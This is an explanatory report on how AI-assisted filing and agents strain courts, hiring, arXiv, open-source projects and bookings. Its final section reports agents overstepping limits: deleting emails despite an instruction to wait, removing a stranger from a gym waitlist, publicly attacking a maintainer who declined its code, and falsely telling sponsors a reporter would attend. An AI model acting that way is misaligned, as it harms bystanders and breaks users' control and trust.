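Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. People can sue in these courts if a jobcentre, the office that pays basic income support, rejects their objection to one of its decisions. If they cannot wait for a judgment, for example because the rent is due, they can file an emergency application for a provisional ruling.

Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, reports figures from a study that welfare organisations and a lawyers' association publicised in the autumn. Between January and July 2026, objections to jobcentre decisions rose 31% compared with the same months of 2025, lawsuits rose about 19% and emergency applications rose 125%. Emergency applications increased in all 16 German federal states and more than doubled in 12.

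Many judges attribute the surge to AI. The president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with Rath (*Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, 2026) that the applications could block the justice system. In Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), that court's president attributes the jump in emergency cases in late 2025 largely to people's use of AI.

Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) reports that judges suspect AI use in a considerable share of basic-income cases, especially where the claimant has no lawyer, and see less of it in fields such as pension law. The judges rely on experience because claimants don't label AI-written submissions.

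Welfare organisations have another explanation. Sell quotes Helena Steinhaus of Sanktionsfrei, which supports people whose benefits have been cut, as saying she is shocked at how harshly jobcentres now decide. The study mentions growing financial pressure on people with low incomes. Germany has also replaced its basic-income benefit with a stricter system, and the Berlin newspaper taz reported in November on a father who lost the payments for his children.

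Both explanations fit the most striking number. A chatbot can tell people that emergency applications exist, which few would have known, and an increase in people who can't pay their rent would also lead to more of these applications. The differences between regions are some evidence that AI isn't the only cause. Some courts reported a 55% rise in cases in 2025, according to Schmitz and colleagues, and Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) recorded a rise of almost 20% across the state of Hesse. But new cases in Saxony, where people have the same chatbots, rose only 8.2%, according to Medienservice Sachsen's *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*. When members of the Bundestag asked the federal government about other branches of the courts, it had no concrete evidence of a recent rise in AI-written filings there either.

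More new cases did not always lead to longer waits. In Duisburg, the number of pending cases grew by only 4.4% in 2025, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. This may not last, because most of the jump in new cases came in the second half of the year.

### Suing without a lawyer

The best data come from American federal courts, which record whether each party has a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for nearly two decades and 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025.

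Several details suggest that AI contributed to the increase. It is concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There is almost no increase in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. All but six states exceeded their highest year before AI. Shah and Levy also ran a random sample of 1,600 complaints, including some filed by lawyers, through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

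Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) objects that Shah and Levy neglected the economy and politics. It points to rising household debt, arguing that people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But that would produce more defendants without lawyers, and Shah and Levy found slightly fewer, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled. The response also says the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% after the 2008 financial crisis. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), which uses the courts' own annual figures for 89 districts, the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022.

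The political argument is stronger. In 2025 the federal government dropped many consumer-protection cases and froze new civil-rights litigation, which left people to sue for themselves in some of the fields where filings rose most. This could well explain part of that year's jump, but it can't explain the rise in 2024, when the share had already climbed from 11.4% to 14.5%. The critic is also right that detectors make mistakes, particularly with non-native English, although this one reassuringly raised only one false alarm in 800 older complaints. Shah and Levy call their study descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise, but on this evidence AI seems likely to be the largest single cause.

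Courts received more cases without a lawyer, and each case also involved more paperwork. The average number of docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in the first 180 days of such a case grew from 16.9 to 23.3. Together, the two increases raised the total number of entries from these cases by 158% per court. Entries per case also rose by 23% when both sides had lawyers. Yet cases took no longer to finish than before the pandemic.

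The results of these lawsuits changed little. Among cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared complaints in civil-rights and some other cases and found a less favourable pattern. Of recent complaints not written on a standard form, 13.9% showed more signs of AI than expected by chance. Judges dismissed 61.1% of these flagged complaints, against 53.6% of the others, and the paper reports no higher win rate for the flagged complaints.

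The two findings are compatible. If a seventh of complaints are dismissed 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point, which is hard to see in quarterly figures. The flagged complaints were more likely to come from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants using AI are not the main explanation.

Employers, landlords and lenders also have to pay lawyers to answer even hopeless complaints. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a count by a law firm that defends employers, which found that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in a year.

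### Making it harder or doing more

A service that gets too many requests can discourage some of them or find a way to handle more. Governments had explicitly responded in 56% of the cases Schmitz and colleagues studied, often just by publishing advice on using AI.

Governments had added friction in 14 of the 84 cases. For example, Japanese officials blocked submissions to a public consultation from certain internet addresses, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. Such measures are quick and have worked before, but they also deter the wrong people, because poorer and less confident applicants give up first. A fee that barely affects a landlord can stop a tenant from applying, an in-person appointment costs an hourly worker a morning's pay, and closing an online channel is hardest on people who can't easily travel.

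German justice ministers now face this choice. On November 20, taz reported that they wanted measures against AI-generated emergency applications and that a "protective fee" was possible. The people who would have to pay it are telling a court that they have no money for rent. The fee also might not work very well. Filing a federal lawsuit in the US costs $405, though courts can waive the fee for people who cannot pay, and this charge did not prevent the surge there.

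Barriers to filing requests do less harm when they target whoever is causing the surge. In the Netherlands, firms filed objections to property valuations on homeowners' behalf and collected fees for it. A reform stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain requests but left homeowners free to object. American records offices could do something similar with data firms. The law professor Margaret Kwoka estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of what commercial requests cost them, so they could charge companies much more without charging residents anything.

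Recent state laws restrict requests more bluntly. Indiana now lets agencies charge requesters from other states, serve residents first and refuse requests they suspect are for data scraping. Advocates of open government fear that such rules will also hinder journalists and immigration lawyers. California has declared that AI systems are not members of the public. This could affect an agent that files requests by itself, but presumably not a person who sends a letter that a chatbot drafted.

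The most common step to increase capacity was to use AI in the office, which happened in 21 cases. British planners use it to summarise opinion across large numbers of public comments. In the US, several federal agencies are buying or already using AI tools to black out exempt passages in records, according to *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026). These tools address one of the main causes of delay, which is reading through records by hand, according to Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026). Applicants pay nothing extra. But if the software wrongly withholds a page or misjudges a claim, the people least able to challenge the mistake will suffer most, unless AI helps them challenge it. US federal courts have less room to increase capacity, because current guidance bars judges from using AI to draft opinions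 and only Congress can create more judgeships.

Redesign was the response in 13 cases, all of them small changes. It is probably the best option for people who struggle with bureaucracy. NRV, for example, proposes a guided online service for social-court applications. A claimant who answers a series of questions about rent, savings and deadlines gives the judge the relevant facts, and nobody has to read 60 pages to find them. Agencies that publish frequently requested records in advance, as Kwoka recommends, avoid the request altogether. The drawback is time. Larger reforms can take years and may need new laws, so an office that waits until the surge arrives will probably end up with fees and limits. (Verifying identity, which stops one person from filing under many names, belongs to a later section.)

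### A burden, or people claiming what they are owed

The Georgetown critic objects most to the word "burden", because it implies that people who finally have help getting to court are a problem to be managed. This criticism has considerable merit. In Germany, between a quarter and a third of completed objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, as did a third of lawsuits. About half of the successful objections succeeded because of the office's errors or omissions. In Scotland, 77% of the commissioner's formal decisions went at least partly in the requester's favour. When offices get so much wrong, a low number of complaints does not show that they are working well.

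People also have few alternatives. Germany has only about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, against more than 11,000 in employment law.

The argument that the surge is a burden rests on the claims that fail. If German objections rose by 31% for a full year, there would be about 155,000 more of them. At last year's success rate, some 40,000 to 50,000 of these would get people money or a decision they were entitled to, and over 100,000 would not. The pattern is similar in America, where settlements within 180 days rose by roughly 500 a quarter and dismissals by about 1,300. Someone has to read all these claims, and people with good cases wait in the same queue as everyone else.

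The argument depends on whether the additional claims are as good as the old ones. In the simple model with equal effort, they should be much worse. American settlement rates suggest they are about as good, which fits the idea that the difficulty of making a claim had been keeping out people with reasonable cases as well as weak ones. Cohen-Sasson's dismissal rates suggest they are somewhat worse. In Saxony, claimants won 21.22% of the cases that judges decided in 2025, down from 23.35% in 2024, Medienservice Sachsen reports. The decline was small and had begun by 2024, since the rate in 2022 was 26.34%.

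The surge includes both worthwhile and needless requests, and the mix differs by service. The increase is easier to defend in benefit cases, where a mistake can leave a family without money for rent, than in records requests that a chatbot has padded with questions the requester didn't care about.

If a benefit's budget assumes that many eligible people won't apply, an agent that helps them all apply would raise the benefit's total cost without anyone having decided to spend more. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments that cannot raise the budget would probably reduce the benefit, including for people who were already claiming it.

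## Jobs, papers, code and reservations when anyone can apply for everything

A benefits office can in principle pay everyone who has a valid claim, but an employer with one vacancy hires one person however many apply, and a restaurant with twenty tables seats twenty parties. When many people compete for few places, easy applications can cause congestion without getting any more people a place. They can also cause signal loss. A signal is something that takes money or effort to produce, or is hard to fake, so a recipient can use it to judge a sender's quality or seriousness. Tailored cover letters and careful bug reports were signals when they took effort to write.

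Congestion and signal loss often occur together but need different remedies. A limit on applications gives employers less to read without making any letter more informative. A skills test helps employers tell applicants apart, but someone may have to mark 500 tests.

### Why everyone sends more

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 100 employers have one vacancy each. If everyone sends 5 applications, each employer gets 50 on average and spends 100 minutes reading them, at two minutes each. If agents let everyone send 50, each employer gets 500 and spends 1,000 minutes, or just over two working days. There are still only 100 jobs, so the average applicant's chance stays at 10%, but the employers together spend 1,500 more hours reading.

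Applicants as a group gain nothing from this, but each has good reason to take part. The table shows one woman's approximate chance of getting a job, assuming employers read every application and choose at random.

| | Everyone else sends 5 | Everyone else sends 50 |
|---|---|---|
| She sends 5 | 10% | 1% |
| She sends 50 | 63% | 10% |

A job applicant does better by sending 50 applications instead of 5, whatever the others do. The others can work this out too, so everybody sends 50 and has the same chance as before. Her 45 extra applications take up 90 minutes of employers' time, a burden that doesn't fall on her. Her own time used to hold her back. At 20 minutes each, those 45 applications would take her 15 hours, but an agent could send them overnight.

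Real employers stop reading once they have a few good candidates, or let software make a first selection, rather than read for 1,000 minutes. Part of the burden therefore falls on applicants whose letters nobody opens. The example also leaves out a possible benefit. An employer with 500 applicants is more likely to have one who suits the job unusually well, but this helps only if the employer can recognise that person.

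### What an employer can learn from a good letter

Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants would be good at a job. Before AI, 15 of those 20 write a letter tailored to the job, and so do 8 of the other 80. An employer who interviews only those 23 will meet 15 good candidates, or 65%. Of the 77 applicants without a tailored letter, only 5 would be good at the job, or about 6%.

With AI, 19 of the good applicants and 72 of the others send a tailored letter. Only 19 of those 91 applicants, or 21%, are good, so choosing among them is barely better than picking names at random. To meet 15 good candidates, the employer has to interview about 72 people. Every letter may be better written than before, but the employer learns little from them because nearly everyone sends one.

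The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 that signals of ability work because able people can produce them more easily, so only they bother. A programmer who knows how to build an online shop can describe the tricky parts of the job in a minute. Someone who doesn't would have to spend an hour finding out what they are, but AI removes most of that difference.

Economist Bo Cowgill, whose forthcoming paper is the subject of the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that AI can blur or sharpen signals, depending on conditions. For example, if the best workers get the most out of AI, the gap between their letters and other people's could widen.

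### Cover letters on a freelance platform

The best evidence on this comes from Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses the site's internal records of about 61,000 coding jobs, each with a budget of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications they received between January 2021 and July 2024. It compares the periods before and after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

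The researchers had a language model grade how well each letter was tailored on nine points, such as whether the writer had evidently read the post and understood the task. The five points about tailoring counted double, and a worker who had pasted in an old letter got no credit for them. Click records showed that before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half between opening the post and applying, so even the old signal did not take much time to produce.

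Before ChatGPT, a cover letter one standard deviation better than average (a clear but quite common difference) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering their price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, a letter that much better still helped a good deal, but only as much as lowering the price by $14.85.

Employers had good reason to care less about the letters. Workers with better letters used to be more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but this link disappeared. Among letters written with an AI tool that the site introduced in April 2023, those that workers had spent longer on tended to score lower. Employers relied more on track records, and the value of a better reputation score, measured the same way, rose from $27.96 to $46.24.

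The records also show congestion. Applications per job rose from 28.9 to 62.7, but the number that employers seriously looked at rose only from about 12 to 17, and an application's chance of success fell by more than half. The number of workers grew by 46%, while applications per worker grew by only 23%. The site had many more newcomers, and some may have applied because writing in English had become easy.

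Even so, the market kept working. The share of posts that led to a hire was only 3% lower than before, and the share of jobs completed was 1% lower.

To estimate what would happen if letters became worthless, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the letters. In this simulation, the main effect was on who got the work. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the combined gain to workers and employers fell by only about 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing letters and the less able ones tended to charge less.

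The 19% and 14% are estimates for a complete loss of the signal, though people often quote them as actual changes in employers' hiring. The real letters had kept more than half their value in 2024. But the simulation leaves out the large increase in applications, so it doesn't include any harm from congestion.

These findings concern people who used AI to write their applications. About 14% of the later applications came from the site's own tool, and nobody knows how many workers used ChatGPT separately. Some automation predated these AI tools. For 27% of all applications, the records show no plausible time spent reading the job post, probably because workers were using software to collect posts.

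Later studies mostly agree that letters have become less informative, but they disagree on who benefits. On the same site, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the AI tool led to better-tailored letters and more replies from employers, and that weak writers' letters improved most. This is the top-to-bottom step in the table above, where one person gains by doing what others haven't yet done. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of recruiters, also found that AI helped weaker applicants write better letters, but the better letters didn't lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI put more value on good letters written without it.

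### What employers use instead

If letters reveal little, employers can rely on what applicants cannot easily polish, such as qualifications and past jobs. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show mathematically when this is the best policy. Suppose applicants with equal records differ in how easily they can embellish a report about themselves. The more they differ, the less an employer can tell whether a good report reflects ability or skill at embellishing. As these differences grow, the best policy approaches ignoring the reports and judging applicants by their records alone.

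That is hard on anyone without a record and may not serve employers well either. On Freelancer.com, visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the estimated differences in workers' ability. Qian and Yu suggest that employers accept people with strong records directly and let some of the others qualify through their reports.

Employers can also change what they ask for. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) concludes that AI eliminates the differences between applicants only if the test stays the same. A routine programming exercise no longer separates good candidates from weak ones, though a task that rewards creative work might. But models keep improving, so a test that works in January could be useless by autumn.

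Using software to read applications saves time but can introduce a new bias. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that employers' AI screeners scored applications written by particular models higher, regardless of the candidate's quality. Applicants who can pay for a favoured model therefore have an advantage. Employers would struggle to notice this because applications aren't labelled with the tool that wrote them.

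### The wider job market

Outside the freelance sites, the figures come mainly from companies that sell recruitment software. Workday's October 2026 report put the median at 69 applicants per filled job, up 19% from 58 a year earlier, according to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026). The rise was 40% in technology and media. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, said job seekers were sending 30% more applications than before the pandemic, according to Burleigh's *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (2026). Greenhouse, whose system handles 22 million applications a month, reports a rise of 239%, according to Bronsdon's interview with its chief executive, *The AI Hiring Doom Loop* (2026). These companies count different things over different periods, so their figures are less contradictory than they look,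 but any one of them alone is a poor guide.

In Workday's survey, 84% of job seekers said they had used AI in their search. That could mean anything from correcting a CV to having an agent apply on its own, and none of the volume figures separates these uses. A shortage of jobs would also raise the number of applicants per job.

The effect of the additional applications on waiting times is unclear. Workday's customers still took about 60 days to fill a job, while Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, describes hiring as taking longer. Even if hiring times hold steady, more applicants may go without an answer, because employers can hire as fast as before by reading the same number of letters from a bigger pile.

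A New Zealand survey by the software company Employment Hero found that 44% of the workforce had experienced an employer going silent during a job search, and 40% had received little or no feedback after a rejection (Edmunds, 2026, *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market*). The company's local manager partly blamed the number of applications. But a quarter of respondents had applied for jobs that were already filled, and 12% for jobs that seemed never to have existed, which are problems employers caused.

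A quarter of hiring managers in the same survey said that their chosen candidate had stopped replying to them. A professor points out in Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* that an application used to show interest as well as ability. An applicant whose agent sends fifty letters may not remember half of them, whereas someone who writes five probably wants all five jobs.

Much of this began well before ChatGPT. In *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, Bagga and Mann (2026) note that the average American job seeker had been out of work for 3.2 months in the 1990s and 5.3 months by the late 2010s, although online job boards had made applying much easier. They argue that easy applications encourage employers to be choosy. An employer who expects fifty more applicants next week has less reason to hire a decent candidate today. Vacancies stay open longer, and while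 some workers find jobs as quickly as ever, employers repeatedly reject others.

In their model, AI strengthens this effect overall by making applications even easier to submit. But weaker signals offset roughly half of the impact of easier applications, because waiting for a better candidate makes less sense if one can't recognise them.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before other experts have reviewed them. arXiv has no fixed number of places, but the volunteer moderators who check submissions and the people who read the papers have limited time.

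arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The last figure led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers. Submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in those last two years, 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Moderators were seeing more thin papers, and more "salami" papers that divide one piece of research into several slices.

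On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, in all fields. Rejected papers count, because moderators spend time on them too. Boboris calls the rule a stopgap. There used to be an obvious practical limit to how fast one person could produce independent papers, and moderators could step in when someone far exceeded it. Now that researchers have AI tools, high output is no longer a clear sign that something is wrong.

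Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. One month proves little about the rule's effect, since academic work is seasonal and submissions might have risen further without it. But a large drop was unlikely, because the limit affects only people who would have submitted three or more papers a month. It also applies to the submitter rather than to all the authors, so five co-authors can still submit ten papers a month between them. The researcher who blogs as telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting.

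The limit also doesn't stop someone from submitting a single thin paper. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that arXiv separately suspends authors for a year if they leave in unmistakable signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. That penalty covers some thin papers, but not those whose authors remove such signs before submitting.

Again, this is people using AI to research and write papers, not agents submitting papers by themselves. Some of the increase is welcome. arXiv allows AI as a research tool, and Boboris attributes part of the growth to tools that make research faster. A mathematician who uses AI to prove three good theorems in a month now has to hold one back or ask a co-author to submit it.

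### Bug reports and code

Open-source software is free for anyone to use and change, and small groups of volunteers maintain much of it. They depend on strangers to report faults and offer improvements. One such project, curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay for reports of security flaws.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in the blog post *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025) that about a fifth of that year's security reports to the project were AI-written nonsense, and only about 5% of all reports had identified a real flaw. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and a few hours. If three people spend an hour on every report and one in 20 is right, the team spends 60 hours reading for each real flaw it finds. At 15%, roughly the success rate of earlier years, it would spend 20 hours.

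The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. In the spammer's inequality, this lowered v, the value of a successful report to the sender. It also ended payments to people who sent good reports.

By April, Stenberg wrote, the nonsense had largely given way to a great many reports, often very good ones, that took hours of work every day. Better AI was helping researchers find real flaws. Fixing these makes curl safer for its users, but the volunteers have no more time than before.

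In most of these cases, a person used AI to find a flaw or write a report and then sent it. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw acted with far less supervision. It offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because the project had set the task aside for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. This is a single incident, but Shambaugh's reason for refusing applies more widely. Newcomers learn to become maintainers by doing easy tasks, so a project that lets agents do them all may have fewer people to look after its code in five years.

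### Tables, tickets and appointments

Reservations don't require a letter, so signal loss hardly arises. Getting one depends on speed and the number of attempts. Suppose a popular restaurant releases 20 tables at nine in the morning and 200 people want one. Today, the tables go to people who remember to book and act quickly. If all 200 have agents, 200 requests arrive in the first second, and the tables go to those with the fastest connections. The number of tables stays the same, and having an agent is no longer an advantage once everyone has one.

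Agents could also make reservations look scarcer than they are. Suppose there are 60 parties and three restaurants with 20 tables each, enough for everyone. If each agent books all three restaurants so that its user can decide later, the first 20 parties take all 60 tables and the other 40 find nothing. When those 20 parties choose, 40 tables become free. This does little harm if it happens a few days ahead, but if it happens an hour before dinner, many of the tables stay empty.

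The same persistence can be useful, because an agent that watches for cancellations can fill a table or a doctor's appointment that would otherwise go unused. But repeated checking creates traffic. If 200 agents compete for perhaps three tables by checking one website every minute for twelve hours, the site receives 144,000 requests.

Agents may also start negotiating earlier. People usually want to get negotiations over with, but Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that an agent's time costs little. It could begin negotiating for a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and keep many negotiations going at once. The owner of a holiday cottage might then get a hundred enquiries eighteen months ahead, most from people who will end up staying elsewhere.

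These are still predictions for ordinary users' agents. Ticket touts have used fast software for many years, and in 2016 the United States banned programs that get around ticket sellers' purchase limits. Muse and Dots can help with bookings, but there is no good public evidence yet that such agents have made tables, tickets or appointments harder to get.

### Could agents also fix the matching?

Shahidi and colleagues, five economists including one who works for Amazon, see reasons for both worry and hope. They describe floods of job applications as an externality that makes screening more expensive for employers and the right candidate harder to pick. They add that people may sensibly ask agents to send messages, offers and applications in bulk, even though each was valuable partly as a signal. They expect platforms to make some actions costly again, for instance by charging for posts.

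Their hopeful argument is that agents make it practical to replace mass applications with something better. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups with a method called deferred acceptance. Each applicant ranks the jobs, and each employer ranks the applicants. A computer then proposes each applicant to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants move on to their next choice, and the process repeats until every applicant either has a place or has run out of choices.

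Say Ana and Ben both prefer the clinic, while Chloe prefers the school. The clinic ranks Ben above Ana, so it keeps Ben, and Ana goes to the school, her second choice. The school prefers Ana to Chloe, so it lets Chloe go. Chloe then tries the clinic, which still prefers Ben, so she ends up at the bakery. No applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. Ana could not have done better by lying about her preferences. A longer list would not have improved her chances at the clinic either, so applicants no longer have a reason to send 50 applications instead of 5.

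Few job markets work this way because hardly anyone can rank hundreds of jobs, and no employer wants to rank a thousand strangers. An agent could produce such a ranking from a paragraph about what somebody wants or from their past choices. Agents could also ask awkward questions on a person's behalf. If all agents routinely asked about maternity leave, a candidate who worries about seeming likely to leave could learn about it without the employer finding out who wanted to know.

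This would deal with congestion much better than with signal loss, because deferred acceptance takes the employers' rankings as given. If their software ranks a thousand polished self-descriptions, the matches will be based on poor information. Employers would need new evidence about applicants, which AI could help provide. Shahidi and colleagues cite a study in which job seekers did better with an AI interviewer than with a human one. Because an AI interview costs almost nothing, employers could interview people whose letters nobody would have read, though candidates may soon have AI help with their answers too.

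Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, are more cautious about whether agents know their users well enough. They discuss a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. The clones can consider an unlimited number of candidates, but each represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When many qualities matter, the small errors add up, and people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. Such a search might work for a job where little matters besides pay and location, but it is much less promising for finding a business partner.

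Even when a match depends on only a few qualities, Hadfield and Koh leave open whether congestion from so many searching agents could cancel the benefits of easier search. They distinguish searching on a shared platform, where software can compare everyone with almost no effort, from searching elsewhere, where an agent has to approach people one at a time. Deferred acceptance needs a shared platform that employers agree to hire through, preferably at the same time. Most jobs open at different times on thousands of separate websites, where an agent's easiest way to help its user is still to send another application.

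## Mistakes and side effects when agents act inside people's accounts

A needless job application wastes a recruiter's time even if the agent that sent it worked as intended. Agents also make mistakes, which can do more damage inside a person's accounts, where a deletion, payment or cancellation takes effect immediately.

### How a reasonable request goes wrong

Suppose a man asks his agent to clear out old mail from companies. He means newsletters, but his words also cover a message from his letting agency with his lease attached, so the goal is ambiguous. Archiving the mail would be enough, but when he connected the account he also allowed the agent to delete, so its permissions are wider than the task requires. He hasn't opened the lease for two years, so the agent wrongly infers that he doesn't need it and deletes it. His email provider erases deleted messages after 30 days, and then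 nobody can undo the mistake. Nobody is watching the agent work, and the man sees only a note that it has removed 1,140 messages. He discovers the loss in spring, when his landlord disputes the deposit.

Each of these five conditions is common and usually harmless. He would not have lost the lease if he had written "newsletters", if the agent could only archive mail, or if he had looked through the deleted mail within a month. An agent's error rate therefore doesn't predict the harm it does very well, because the harm also depends on what the agent can change and who checks its work.

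### Accidents reported so far

The best-known loss of data happened in a similar way. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

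Dataconomy reports that the larger inbox triggered a process that removed her instruction to wait. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so OpenClaw compresses the older parts of a long session, and the instruction was probably lost then. It had existed only in the conversation, and no setting in the email account prevented the agent from deleting anything.

Unwanted purchases have been less dramatic. Koebler recalls a February 2025 Washington Post report about an OpenAI agent that spent $31 ordering eggs from the wrong shop.

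The mistakes with the emails and the eggs affected only the people who had chosen to use an agent, but a mistake in Melbourne harmed a stranger. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot* (Tidy, 2026), a BBC report, describes what happened to Andrew Bird, who runs a company that makes AI document tools and had been using an OpenClaw agent for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings. In April he asked it to get him into a pilates class that was often full, and it booked him into classes months ahead, against the gym's rules. Bird then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for another class. The agent removed the person at the top, which moved Bird from fourth place to third.

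The agent reported, "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1." The waiting list was live, so the test removed that person. When Bird asked the agent to reverse the change, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to the Australian magazine Information Age. He then had it write a report to alert the gym's owners. ABC News Australia first reported the story in August, based on Bird's own account.

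Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the original request innocuous, which is fair. A person asked to get a friend up a waiting list would phone the gym or watch for cancellations, and wouldn't need to be told not to remove strangers. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), uses the term "specification gaming" for shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but conflict with what the user meant. The harm was small, but the person who lost the place had no part in the decision and no obvious way to learn that an agent was involved.

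A Dot also caused trouble for the people it emailed when a co-founder of the AI startup Plato asked it to organise an office move. In a few days it sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers, often three or four in a row, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary of a Business Insider story (*ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами*). When someone suggested meeting at 9:00, it asked whether that meant Pacific time. It gave some recipients unnecessary details about others, and one thread grew so long that the new building's administrator had to start another. The movers complained that they couldn't keep up.

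At two minutes an email, those 300 emails took ten hours of other people's time, and the co-founder still had no confirmed movers. He had contributed to the problem by telling the Dot to manage by itself whenever it sent him questions.

An agent can also succeed at an errand for its user while misleading other people. The Guardian's *An AI bot invited me to its party in Manchester* describes an OpenClaw agent called Gaskell that falsely told dozens of potential sponsors that the paper's reporter had agreed to cover its party. It also misled the reporter into expecting food. About 50 people still came, and the reporter had a pretty good night.

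ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that agents have also left AI companies' test environments, but those incidents are evidence about a different setting from people's accounts.

### Once in 500 days, or 20,000 times a day

Stories like these show what can happen, but not how often. The number of accidents depends on three things:

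incidents per day = users × actions per user per day × chance that an action has a harmful side effect

Suppose agents take 20 actions a day for each of 10 million users, and 1 action in 10,000 causes an incident. There would be 20,000 incidents a day, but each user would have one only every 500 days on average.

This may be worthwhile for the user. If the agent saves ten minutes a day, it saves about 83 hours between accidents, and most accidents take far less time than that to fix. Nearly half of all users would go a whole year without an accident and could sincerely tell their friends that the agent is safe.

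Across all users, there would be 20,000 accidents a day. If one in ten harms somebody else, 2,000 people a day lose a place in a queue or act on a false message, even though the agent hasn't saved them any time. If one in a thousand is serious, such as a lost lease or an expensive nonrefundable flight, there are 20 serious accidents a day. That is enough for a new news story every day, although the average user would have a serious accident only about once every 1,370 years.

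The time agents save also grows with the number of users, so the large total of accidents doesn't prove that agents make life worse. Ten million people who each save ten minutes a day save about 1.7 million hours between them, and the 20,000 accidents would have to waste more than 83 hours each to cancel that out. A stronger complaint is that some of the losses fall on people who aren't using the agent. A user who saves 83 hours and loses three is still well ahead, but a stranger who loses three hours to someone else's agent has no savings to offset them.

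All of these inputs are guesses apart from the number of users, and even that is generous. Muse's 2.5 million or so daily users would have 5,000 incidents a day at the same rates. The chance of harm is the hardest to guess. One way to arrive at 1 in 10,000 is to suppose that the agent gets one action in 50 wrong, that one in ten of those errors would matter, that people and software fail to catch one in ten of the errors that matter, and that nobody can undo half of what they miss. Changing any one of these assumptions changes the total:

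| What changes | Incidents per day | Each user has one every |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 500 days |
| The error rate halves | 10,000 | 1,000 days |
| The error rate halves, and people delegate three times as much | 30,000 | 333 days |
| Nobody can undo a tenth of missed errors, instead of half | 4,000 | 2,500 days |
| Nobody checks anything | 200,000 | 50 days |

In this example, an end to checking does far more harm than a doubling of the agent's error rate would.

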